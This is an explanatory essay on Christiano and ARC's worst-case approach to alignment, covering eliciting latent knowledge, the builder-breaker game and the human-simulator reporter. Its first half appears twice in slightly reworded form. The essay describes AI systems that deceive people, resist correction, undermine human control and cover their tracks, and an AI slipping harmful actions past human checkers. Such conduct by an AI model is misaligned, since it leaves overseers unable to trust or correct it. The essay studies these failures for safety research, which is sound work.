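# Does worst-case framing make AI alignment problems tractable?

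## What it means to demand that an alignment method work in the worst case

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. Researchers who take a worst-case approach to it propose a way of training an AI, then look for any plausible situation in which the training would produce an AI that deceives people and resists correction. If they find one, they drop or change the proposal, even if the situation is very unlikely. Paul Christiano, who set out the approach in 2021, thinks this demand, though harsh, could make alignment easier to solve.

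Before 2021, Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. According to the LessWrong forum's page on ARC, it wants an alignment strategy that companies could adopt now and that would keep working on future systems. Christiano's blog post *My research methodology* (2021) and ARC's long report on one particular problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), lay out the programme. Christiano later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (Patel's 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano*) and announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he was back as ARC's executive director.

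### What training leaves open

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The largest networks have trillions of them. Training sets the weights automatically. Developers start with random weights, give the network an example, and measure how far its output is from the output they wanted. This measure is called the loss. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to more examples. After many rounds, the network does well on the training examples.

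Many different settings of the weights can do equally well on those examples. Suppose the examples are just three points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line y = x passes through all of them, and so does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the extra term is zero at each point. At x = 4, the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. To choose between them, you need a further assumption about which formulas are more natural or, with a neural network, about which formulas gradient descent tends to find.

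Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give a more worrying version. An AI guards a diamond, and its developers train a network to answer questions about whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases that people can check. The resulting network might report what the AI has worked out about the diamond, or it might report what a person watching the camera feed would believe. These two possible networks give the same answers on every training case, so they have the same loss, and they differ only when somebody fools the camera. The researchers say it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find.

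Developers can influence the outcome by changing the data or penalising complicated solutions, but in *Returning to ARC* Christiano described the available tools as very crude. He can measure how often a current model solves random mathematics problems by testing it, but he cannot work out that rate by studying the weights. He adds that nobody knows which changes to the inputs would make the model stop working.

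### The failure that the standard is about

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) focuses on one kind of failure, an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He calls such an AI egregiously misaligned. A model that gives bad medical advice because it has learned wrong facts is a problem, but it isn't egregiously misaligned. Christiano doesn't ask a training method to prevent every mistake on every input, which no method could do.

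This narrowness is why he thinks a guarantee might be possible at all. In the comments under the post, he compares egregious misalignment to opening a compressed file and finding that the computer now records your keystrokes and sends them to a stranger. Software may well be that insecure by default, but he thinks a programmer should be able to rule out this particular disaster, however compression turns out to work. By contrast, when asked whether engineers should be able to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, he says his gut reaction is to wonder why that would be possible.

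One commenter objected that this makes the failure sound exotic, when you should expect it from any simple training scheme that someone could write down today. Christiano changed his wording but kept what he presents as an intuition, that a program searching for ingenious ways to kill its author must contain an avoidable mistake. By September 2026 he no longer treated the failure as hypothetical, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that recent incidents suggest the danger of AI agents undermining human control and covering their tracks is more than theoretical.

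### Worst case and average case

The two standards come from the study of algorithms, and sorting a list illustrates the difference. Quicksort, a popular method, picks one item, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats the process on each part. If it always picks the first item, it needs roughly 25 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order. But if the list is already in order, every split leaves all the remaining items on one side, and quicksort needs about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them, needs fewer than 20 million comparisons on any list of that length.

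Under the average-case standard, a programmer judges a sorting method by its average speed on the lists she expects, weighted by how likely each one is. This version of quicksort passes if the lists arrive shuffled. It fails the worst-case standard, under which she judges a method by its speed on whichever possible list takes it longest to sort.

Each standard can mislead. Average-case analysis is only as good as the programmer's guess about which lists will turn up. If users keep re-sorting lists that are nearly in order, the programmer has averaged over the wrong ones. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, calls this overfitting to a distributional assumption. Worst-case analysis can be far too pessimistic. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and links are the same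 apart from how their points are labelled. Computer scientists know no method that is efficient (runs in polynomial time) on every pair of networks, yet they can settle almost all pairs quickly.

In alignment, the training method takes the place of the sorting method. The "lists" are all the possible facts about what networks learn, how they behave on new inputs, and how they change as they get bigger. Christiano points out in *My research methodology* that most ideas for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on the details of such facts. An average-case argument would be that networks usually learn the honest answer, so the method will usually be fine. The worst-case standard requires the method to work in every case that nobody can rule out.

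A commenter on Christiano's post described four standards that developers might hold an alignment scheme to, from loosest to strictest. Some developers are content once they can tell a story about how their scheme works. More careful ones want failure not to be the most likely outcome. Christiano wants no plausible failure, and a true paranoiac would want no failure that is logically and physically possible. Christiano replied that the last two standards blend into each other and that he saw no need to separate them sharply. He considers a failure story plausible until someone shows that it isn't.

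### Why the method must also be competitive

As stated so far, the demand can be met by never building AI. Christiano acknowledged this when a commenter said that of course the failure is preventable, replying that the claim is trivial only if it means not running AI. He therefore adds a competitiveness condition, rejecting a method if he can tell a story in which it is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. An uncompetitive method costs much more, or performs much worse, than the ordinary method that ignores safety.

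Christiano and colleagues start from an ordinary training method, the "unaligned benchmark". The safe version must use a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and do about as well at the original task. Ideally, the overhead would grow more slowly than the resources the benchmark uses. Christiano leaves the exact overhead to experiment, but says it matters a great deal whether the safe method needs 1.01 times the resources or 101 times. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still has this aim. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) refers to a "manageable alignment tax", where the tax is the extra resources needed to make a system safe.

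The condition rules out one proposal for the diamond problem, which is to have AI assistants do science on people's behalf until people understand everything the guarding AI understands. Christiano and colleagues reject this proposal even if the assistants are perfectly trustworthy, because gradient descent might find useful knowledge much more efficiently than any process that people can follow. In their example, training a stronger successor to AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, could easily be far more expensive if the model also had to be able to explain why each protein folds as it does.

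If AIs that choose incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, there will be strong incentives to build them. Even if most people agree to use less effective AIs, someone may deploy them despite the risk. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano asked what people would delegate their work to instead if nothing else were comparably efficient, and he called opting out a potentially very hard coordination problem.

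That is also a pessimistic assumption, but about people rather than networks. Governments might agree on limits, in which case an uncompetitive method could be good enough. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, remarks that researchers who ask for competitive solutions want ones that don't depend on coordination, though most of them don't believe there will be no useful coordination at all. I think it's fair to separate the two assumptions, because a method that fails only on competitiveness may still be well worth having.

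## What it means to demand that an alignment method work in the worst case

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. In one approach, worst-case alignment research, researchers propose a way of training an AI, then look for any plausible situation in which the training would produce an AI that deceives people and resists correction. If they find one, they drop or change the proposal, even if the situation is very unlikely. Paul Christiano, who set out the approach in 2021, thinks this strict demand could, counterintuitively, make alignment easier to solve.

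Before founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in 2021, Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. There he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. According to the LessWrong forum's page on ARC, its researchers want an alignment strategy that companies could adopt now and that would keep working on future systems. Christiano's 2021 blog post *My research methodology* lays out the programme, as does ARC's long report on one particular problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published that December. Christiano later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as Patel notes in the interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he announced that he was back as ARC's executive director.

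### What training leaves open

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The largest networks have trillions of them. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They start with random weights, give the network an example, and measure the loss, which is how far the network's output is from the output they wanted. A procedure called gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss and makes those changes. This is repeated with more examples, and after many rounds the network does well on the training examples.

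Many different settings of the weights can do equally well on those examples. Suppose the examples are three points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line y = x passes through all of them. So does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the extra term is zero at each point. But at x = 4 the line gives 4 and the curve gives 10. You need a further assumption about which formulas are more natural to choose between them, and with a neural network you need an assumption about which formulas gradient descent tends to find.

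Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give a more worrying version. An AI guards a diamond, and its developers train a network to answer questions about whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases that people can check. One possible network reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond. Another reports what a person watching the camera feed would believe. Both give the same answers on every training case, so they have the same loss, and they differ only when somebody fakes what the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which of the two gradient descent would find.

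Developers can influence the outcome, for instance by changing the data or penalising complicated solutions, but Christiano described the available tools as very crude in *Returning to ARC*. He can measure how often a current model solves random mathematics problems by testing it, but he cannot work out that rate by studying the weights. He adds that nobody knows which changes to the inputs might make the model stop working.

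### The failure that the standard is about

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) singles out one kind of failure, an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He calls such an AI "egregiously misaligned". He doesn't ask a training method to prevent every mistake on every input, which no method could do. A model that gives bad medical advice because it has learned wrong facts is a problem, but it isn't egregiously misaligned.

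The narrowness is part of why he thinks a guarantee might be possible at all. In the comments under the post, he compares egregious misalignment to opening a compressed file and finding that the computer now records your keystrokes and sends them to a stranger. Software may well be that insecure by default, but a programmer ought to be able to rule out this particular disaster, whatever turns out to be true about how compression works. He does not have the same intuition about designing a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, where his gut reaction is to wonder why that would be possible.

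One commenter objected that this makes the failure sound exotic, when you should expect it from any simple training scheme that someone could write down today. Christiano changed his wording but kept his stated intuition that a program searching for ingenious ways to kill its author must contain an avoidable mistake. The failure looks less hypothetical than it did in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that recent incidents suggest the danger of AI agents undermining human control and covering their tracks is more than theoretical.

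### Worst case and average case

The two standards come from the study of algorithms, and sorting a list shows the difference between them. One method, quicksort, picks an item, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats the process on each part. If it always picks the first item, it needs roughly 25 million comparisons to sort a million items in random order. But if the list is already in order, every split leaves all the remaining items on one side, and quicksort needs about 500 billion comparisons. Another method, merge sort, sorts the two halves of the list separately and then merges them. It needs fewer than 20 million comparisons on any list of that length.

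Under the average-case standard, a programmer judges a sorting method by its running time on the lists she expects, weighted by how likely each one is. This version of quicksort passes if the lists arrive shuffled. It fails under the worst-case standard, where she judges the method by whichever list that could arrive would take it longest to sort.

Both standards can mislead. Average-case analysis depends on a guess about which lists will turn up, and if users keep re-sorting lists that are nearly in order, the programmer has averaged over the wrong ones. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, describes this as overfitting to a distributional assumption. Worst-case analysis can be far too pessimistic. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives the example of graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and links are the same except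 for how the points are labelled. Computer scientists know of no method that is efficient (meaning it runs in polynomial time) on every pair of networks, but they can settle almost all pairs quickly.

In alignment, the training method takes the place of the sorting method. The "lists" are all the possible facts about what networks learn, how they behave on new inputs, and how they change as they get bigger. Christiano points out in *My research methodology* that most ideas for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on the details of such facts. The worst-case standard requires the method to work in every case that nobody can rule out. An average-case argument, such as that the method will usually work because networks usually learn the honest answer, is not enough.

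A commenter on Christiano's post described four standards for ruling out failure, from loosest to strictest. Some developers are content once they can tell a story about how their scheme works. More careful ones want failure not to be the most likely outcome. Christiano wants no plausible failure at all, and a true paranoiac would want no failure that is logically and physically possible. Christiano answered that the boundary between the last two is blurry and that he saw no need for a firm line. He treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't.

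### Why the method must also be competitive

As stated so far, the demand could be met by never building AI. When a commenter called it trivial that the failure is preventable, Christiano replied that this is trivial only if preventing it can mean not running AI. He therefore adds a second condition, and rejects a method if he can tell a story in which it is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. An uncompetitive method costs much more, or performs much worse, than the ordinary method that ignores safety.

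Christiano and colleagues start from an ordinary training method, the "unaligned benchmark", and require the safe version to use a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and do about as well at the original task. Ideally the overhead would grow more slowly than the resources the benchmark itself needs. Christiano leaves the exact overhead to experiment, but says it really matters whether the safe method needs 1.01 times or 101 times the resources. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still have this aim, which the center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) calls a "manageable alignment tax", the tax being the overhead of making a system safe.

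The condition rules out one proposal for the diamond problem, which is to have AI assistants speed up science until people understand everything the guarding AI understands. Christiano and colleagues reject this proposal even assuming the assistants are trustworthy, because gradient descent might find useful knowledge with far fewer resources than any process that people can follow. They compare training a stronger successor to AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, with training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model could easily take far more resources to train.

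An agreement to accept less efficient AI for the sake of safety might not hold. If AIs that choose incomprehensible plans turn out to be very effective, there will be strong incentives to build them, and someone may deploy them despite the risk. Christiano asked in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) what people would delegate their work to instead if nothing else were comparably efficient, and said that opting out of using such AIs might be a very hard coordination problem.

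Requiring an alignment method to be competitive means making a pessimistic assumption about people, since governments might agree on limits under which an uncompetitive method could be good enough. Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, remarks that much of the motivation for seeking competitive solutions is to avoid depending on coordination, rather than a belief that no useful coordination will happen. This assumption should be kept separate from the one about networks, because a method whose only failing is that it is uncompetitive may still be well worth having.

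### The claimed benefits

Christiano admits that the worst-case demand sets a much higher bar and may be impossible to meet. He argues that if someone can meet it, the work could be easier in several ways. Some of the benefits claimed for the approach come from his and ARC's texts, and others from algorithms and cryptography.

- A clear test of success. One plausible failure is enough to sink a proposal. Christiano and colleagues claim outright that this gives them a strong enough feedback loop to make real progress, and they liken its role to that of proof or experiment in other fields. The idea of a crisp test is partly a loan from algorithm design, where a researcher can write out the bad list in full. Nobody can write out a whole world, and Christiano concedes that his problem statement is "incredibly imprecise".
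- Fast work on paper with toy cases. Both texts from 2021 contain this claim outright. It is often easier to think of one story in which a method fails than to find out how the method behaves in practice, and very simple cases are fair game because the method has to work there too.
- Solutions that combine and scale. ARC states the scaling half outright: its researchers want strategies that work however large models become and whatever they learn. They make no general claim that solutions combine, and only sketch how an answer to the diamond problem might fit with other ideas into one larger plan. The general claim is a loan from algorithms. As Roughgarden's introduction to *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* (2020) explains, a good worst-case guarantee frees users from having to know which inputs matter. A programmer can therefore put merge sort inside a bigger program without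 checking what lists the program will produce.

Roughgarden observes that a remarkable number of basic computational problems have algorithms with excellent worst-case guarantees, enough to fill most of an undergraduate course. Alignment had no such record in 2021. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that appears to work at 25–50%, and said he believed the task was possible largely because of a "soup of optimistic intuitions".

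### Three reasons to assume the worst

People assume the worst for different reasons, and Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* after catching himself mixing up two of them.

Sometimes the worst case is what we should expect, because an adversary is trying to bring it about. Suppose an AI is already misaligned and ten smart people check its proposed actions for traps. It will probably come up with something harmful that they miss. It isn't reassuring that only a small share of possible actions are disastrous, because the AI is searching for exactly those.

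Sometimes most of the possible outcomes are bad even though there is no adversary. For example, gradient descent may produce a misaligned AI if most of the networks it could find are misaligned. The risk then depends on what proportion of those networks are misaligned. If half of them were aligned, Shlegeris says, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving, and a rare bad network that training never produces does no damage.

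People also sometimes assume the worst case because it is easier to reason about. The cryptographers who invented public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they didn't think this was usually true. They wanted a method that would also work in any milder situation, and this assumption was easier to handle than a realistic account of who spies on whom. If they had failed, they would have learned that people need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

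Shlegeris has a good test for telling these apart, which is to ask how you would answer someone who calls your scenario far-fetched. If there is an adversary, you say that the scenario is odd but that something is selecting for it. If you think most outcomes are bad, you deny that it is far-fetched and argue about the proportions. If you are in the cryptographer's position, you can simply agree, and say that you want to solve the problem anyway because the solution would work however the facts turn out. (He lists other reasons too, such as working where effort makes the most difference, or stamping out many small risks that add up.)

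Christiano's claim that the worst case is easier is the same kind of claim as the cryptographer's. When Christiano and colleagues imagine a network that reasons in an unrealistically tidy way, they say that a training strategy must still work there, regardless of how likely such a network is. So pointing out that real networks are messier doesn't refute them. For the same reason, their failure stories, taken alone, are weak evidence that real training will go wrong, because that depends on how common the bad networks are.

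Their report also contains a forecast. They fear that a method which works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. That is a reason to prepare for hard cases even if doing so is slow and painful, so it can't support the claim that worst-case framing makes the work easier. A critic of that claim would do better to show that the pessimistic assumptions make the problem impossible, or that researchers who work on the extreme cases don't make faster progress, than to call the scenarios far-fetched.

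## How a single counterexample serves as the test of success

Christiano and colleagues treat research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which the method fails. They play it on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to train a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. A round has five steps:

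1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a simple imaginary world in which the method might fail.
3. The builder describes the model that she hopes training will produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. She can ask for more details and look for contradictions in them, or argue that training would find the good model after all.

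If the builder wins the argument at step 5, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new method, although she can often first revise the model she was hoping for. One person can play both roles, and Christiano describes his own work as switching between them.

### The SmartVault

The guarded diamond sits in a building called the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but they don't know how to work the machinery, so an AI does it. The main part of this AI is the predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI tries many sequences on the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video would look best to a human judge.

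Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop the thief, while another might put a convincing fake on the pedestal or feed the camera a false picture. The predicted video looks equally good in each case. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough AI might find plans that fool all of them, and Christiano and colleagues would rather not rely on extra sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

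"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the AI what happened. If the predictor correctly predicts what a hacked camera will show, then something in its calculations must reflect the hacking. The proposal therefore adds a second output to the network, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The hard part is training the reporter to answer honestly.

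### Playing the first round

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy questions. Developers let a weak AI run the SmartVault, so that any tampering is obvious and people can follow everything the AI does and label each case with the right answers. The builder hopes that a reporter trained on these cases will also answer honestly in harder ones, where people can't tell what happened. This hope has some basis, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that into words.

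The breaker replies with a test case in which the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of how facts depend on one another, with probabilities attached. Each node stands for a fact or a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Inference means fixing the nodes you have observed and calculating how likely the possible values of the other nodes are.

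Suppose the person watching the vault reasons with a Bayes net that has three nodes: whether a thief took the diamond, whether someone faked the camera image, and whether the camera shows a diamond. She thinks there is a 1% chance of a theft, that 1% of thieves fake the image, and that nobody else does. So the chance of no theft is 0.99, and the chance of a theft with a faked image is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If she sees a diamond on the screen, these are the only two possible explanations. She puts the chance of a theft at 0.0001 / (0.99 + 0.0001), or about 1 in 10,000, and says that the diamond is safe. She can also see the list of actions that the AI took, but it is too complicated for her to learn anything from it.

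The predictor can have a very different net. It might have one node for each point in space, recording what is there, and no node for the diamond's location. It can also work out what the actions do, so if they fake the camera image while a thief takes the diamond, its net will reflect that.

The builder now describes the reporter she wants, the direct translator, which converts what the predictor has worked out into the terms that people use. If the person's options for the diamond's location are "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country", the direct translator finds the point in space where the diamond is, picks the option that covers that point, and answers that the diamond is gone.

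The breaker describes a different reporter, the human simulator. It takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It then works out what the person would conclude from them, as in the calculation above, and gives that as its answer: the diamond is safe.

In the training cases, any tampering is obvious, so whatever the person would believe is true. The two reporters therefore have the same loss, which is enough to defeat the proposal. The breaker doesn't have to show that training would produce the human simulator, or even that it probably would. The builder would need some other reason to think that gradient descent will find the reporter she wants, and she hasn't given one.

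Labelling mistakes would make things worse. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get three wrong. The human simulator makes the same three mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator answers those three cases correctly and is marked wrong, so training favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside, partly because they see several ways to reduce errors and partly because the proposal fails even with perfect labels. In later rounds they try richer data and penalties on the reporter's complexity, among other ideas, and find nothing that works in the worst case.

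### What the breaker has to show

A breaker can't win with just any bad model that fits the data. For example, a reporter could answer correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana" to everything. If all the training data came from other years, it would score perfectly. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because they expect ordinary techniques that discourage needless complexity to handle them.

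To win, the breaker has to argue that the model gives a clearly bad answer even though it knows better. First, she must show that the model understands the question. The model understands it well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. A model that has never learned what "diamond" refers to might give a false answer without hiding anything.

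The breaker must also show that the answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually requires a question about something concrete and a case that isn't borderline. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, then "the diamond is still there" is plainly false. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, the right answer is much less clear, so she should choose a different example.

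Finally, the breaker must show that the model knows its answer is wrong. The clearest evidence is that the model correctly predicts an event's consequences while denying that the event happened. In the SmartVault, the predictor might forecast footage of a diamond because it has worked out that the thief will leave a convincing fake. If the reporter then says the real diamond is still in the room, she has a strong case. The human simulator would give this false answer no matter how simple the question was or how well the predictor understood the world.

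The players can leave out a lot of detail. The proposal to train on easy questions doesn't specify the size of the network or the wording of the questions, because the human simulator is a problem whatever those are. At first the breaker tries to defeat a whole family of methods at once. If she can't, the builder adds details, which gives the breaker something more specific to attack.

Anyone who leaves a step vague must be able to make it more precise if asked. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who writes an informal proof because she expects she could formalise it. If a counterexample turns out not to work when the breaker tries to spell it out, they take that as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far. The builder can also object that the test case leaves out something important. If she thinks people learn in a way no Bayes net captures, she can demand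 a new test case that includes that kind of learning.

### Two ways for the game to end

The game could end with a method that nobody can break. Christiano and colleagues would then consider the method ready for testing in practice, which is a weaker claim than saying it is safe. In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he doesn't expect a literal proof of safety. At best he expects some convincing arguments, plus years in which people have tried and failed to come up with a plausible failure story. Even then, experiments might reveal a failure nobody had anticipated, or a way in which reality differs from the theory.

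The game could also end with a test case for which every method the researchers can think of fails, leading them to doubt that the problem can be solved at all. Christiano calls this a second kind of "victory condition". If such a case is simple, it might show what makes alignment hard and which extra facts about real networks a working method would have to rely on.

Both endings depend on what the players think of. A method may be unbroken only because nobody has tried hard enough to break it. A case that defeats every known method might not defeat the next one, unless somebody proves that no method can handle it.

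### What "knows" means

The three things that the breaker must show depend on the word "knowledge", which nobody has defined. This matters for the claim that the approach has a clear test of success. Christiano and colleagues say that they have no formal definition of "knowledge", and that they don't really expect to have a formal definition of the problem until they have solved it. Until then, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

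They list criteria for a good counterexample. The question should be about something real that has observable effects, and people should roughly understand those effects. The true answer and the model's answer should be very different. Some feature of the model's calculations should reliably track the fact in question and improve the model's predictions. A case that meets all these criteria is strong evidence against a method, but it isn't conclusive, because the builder may still argue that the model didn't really know the fact.

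They reply that none of this has mattered so far, because the methods they have looked at fail in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew. If a method ever gets good enough that researchers have to argue about whether the AI "really" knew, that will be a big step forward. I think this justifies rejecting the baseline, because you don't need a theory of knowledge to see what is wrong with a reporter that says the diamond is safe when the predictor has worked out how the thief will take it.

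The test leaves out many harder cases, so a method could pass it and still handle them badly. Suppose an AI understands that viruses cause flu, but the people asking it questions blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, should the AI say that there was miasma in the room? Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept this as a compelling counterexample, because people's idea of miasma isn't detailed enough to settle the answer.

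They think answering the simple questions may be enough for safety anyway. If things are going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy, and if that ever becomes ambiguous, something has already gone wrong. This argument is about what people need to know to stay safe, and winning the game wouldn't show that it is right.

### Where "plausible" stops

The word "plausible" is more problematic. The levels of caution in the previous section come from a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, on *My research methodology*. He also listed a fifth level, "security mindset", which requires a written argument that the scheme won't fail, built from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

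Kokotajlo then asked what counts as plausible. Counting almost any story would make Christiano's standard the same as the paranoiac's, while counting only fairly likely ones would bring it closer to asking only that failure not be the most likely outcome. Christiano didn't want to draw a firm line. He replied that it's fine if the best remaining failure story gets less and less plausible over time, until it is obviously completely implausible. He saw the fifth level as a later stopping point for the same method. Researchers could look for failure stories for a while, then start trying to argue that there can't be any.

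That's a sensible way to keep working, but it gives two researchers no way to resolve a disagreement about a particular story. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the general approach, asked how Christiano decides that a story is good enough to send him back to looking for a new method. Shah's example was iterated amplification, which repeatedly trains a model to match a person who has help from copies of the previous model. People had said early on that it might struggle with translation if the people involved knew only one of the two languages. Christiano's later objection to the method looked to Shah like a clearer and more general version of the same worry, so he asked what had changed.

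Christiano answered that his bar for a plausible story is low, and that he didn't think iterated amplification had ever been free of failure stories. But he said that until mid-2017 he had thought something like it might work without too many big changes, and that there is no clear line between changing a method a lot and replacing it. So a counterexample can rule out a method as it stands without showing whether to repair it or give up on it.

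In another exchange under the post, Shah pointed out that one story seems to work against everything. The developers fail to consider some situation, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and the rule fails when that situation comes up. Christiano said that he starts roughly there, then asks what the rule is and why it leads to disaster. He keeps asking for more detail until the story becomes inconsistent or he has to admit it seems plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion, since nobody could specify a whole model. Shah said he didn't feel able to apply the method himself, though he wasn't judging how good it was.

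Asking for detail does sometimes expose a flawed failure story. Christiano gives an example involving imitative generalisation, a method that searches for a model of the world that people can understand and use to make predictions. In his story, an AI learns to simulate the world in terms of atoms, and people can't find the things they care about in the simulation. When he looked more closely, he found that this was impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself in full detail. But when he changed the story so that the AI uses a simpler model that is still alien to people, the same difficulty arose, so correcting the mistake didn't save the method.

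Putting the burden of proof on the builder also helps the breaker. For example, she objects to having AI assistants do science because gradient descent might find some knowledge much more efficiently. The builder can ask about one piece of knowledge after another, and the breaker can answer "no" each time. Christiano and colleagues admit they don't see how the builder would catch her in a contradiction. They would accept a good argument that people can learn anything gradient descent can, but until someone provides one, the breaker wins. Because the builder must handle "every case that cannot be ruled out," a breaker can win without understanding much about how networks learn.

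The builder also has some flexibility. If every method looks bound to fail, Christiano may add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and discard the failure stories that violate it. He wants researchers to state such assumptions openly, which helps, but they don't agree on a complete list before the game starts, so a story that counts as a counterexample this year might be ruled out next year.

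A later reviewer on LessWrong, who admired the post, described its standards for a plausible failure story and for a doomed method as judgment calls. That seems right to me, but some of the calls are much easier than others. The first round needs very little judgment, because the breaker describes the bad model and shows that it fits the training data, and the builder has no answer. Deciding whether an exotic story about alien models of physics could happen takes much more. The game has a fairly clear test of failure but no point at which a method passes, so success just means that people have run out of objections.

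### The precedent in cryptography

In *My research methodology*, Christiano gives early cryptography as an example of a field that started with similarly imprecise problems. In his account, researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about your secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security.

*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) set out one of the most important of these definitions. It improved on earlier public-key schemes, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. Those schemes relied on trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without the secret. Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that a function that is hard to reverse for a random number might be easy to reverse for an English sentence. It might also hide most of a message but leak the rest, so an eavesdropper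 could learn something without reversing it. Richard Lipton had shown that in one scheme for playing poker over the telephone, a player could easily work out one bit of information about cards that were supposed to stay hidden.

They then work through something very like a builder-breaker game. The task is to send a single bit, 0 or 1, in secret. The first idea is to pick a large random number, put the secret bit in an agreed position among its binary digits, and encrypt the number. This can fail because an encryption function can be hard to reverse and still reveal a particular digit.

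Their example is a function that raises a fixed number g to a secret power x and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime p. With g = 3 and p = 7, the powers from 1 to 6 give 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The even powers give 2, 4 and 1, which are exactly the remainders you get when you divide square numbers by 7 (leaving out multiples of 7). An eavesdropper can test for such remainders quickly even when p is enormous, so she can tell whether x is odd or even, and therefore learn its last binary digit, without finding x.

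The next idea, from Donald Johnson, is to hide the position as well. The sender picks a number with 100 binary digits, in which the first 7 give the position of the secret among the other 93. But the encryption might leak those first 7 digits and one of the other 93. One time in 93, the leaked digit is the secret. The rest of the time, the eavesdropper has to guess, so overall she is right about 50.5% of the time, which is still better than tossing a coin.

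Goldwasser and Micali defined what they wanted instead of patching the scheme again. Their definition, called semantic security, requires that an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted message can efficiently work out nothing about its contents that she couldn't have efficiently worked out without seeing it. They built a scheme that uses random coin tosses, so that the same message has many possible encryptions, and proved that it meets the definition, assuming that a certain problem in number theory is hard. The proof dealt with all the stories about partial leaks at once, including ones that nobody had thought of yet.

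Goldwasser and Micali object to Johnson's idea because a trapdoor function could leak those particular digits. They don't produce one that does, but the possibility is enough for them to keep looking. In alignment, the breaker makes the same kind of argument about the human simulator. Informal, worst-case objections can therefore be useful before a field has its definitions. In cryptography, they helped to show what the definition had to cover.

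Mathematicians had already defined trapdoor functions, so they could check whether the definition ruled out a leak, and anyone who doubted the answer could work through the mathematics. But there is no comparable definition of which models gradient descent might produce, so the breaker has to rely on what seems plausible to her. Christiano accepts that a traditional theorist's sense of what counts as a hard case is better grounded than his. He also concedes that most of theoretical computer science gets past the informal stage quickly. He attributes this partly to the field's preference for problems that are easy to formalise, and notes that very few people have worked on alignment in his way, so the informal stage of that work may not have been unusually long.

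The cryptography precedent was also picked with hindsight. Cryptographers found a definition that worked, but that is little evidence of how often researchers who start with vague stories find one. ARC has since tried to replace its own stories with formal conjectures, so the comparison partly depends on whether that work succeeds.

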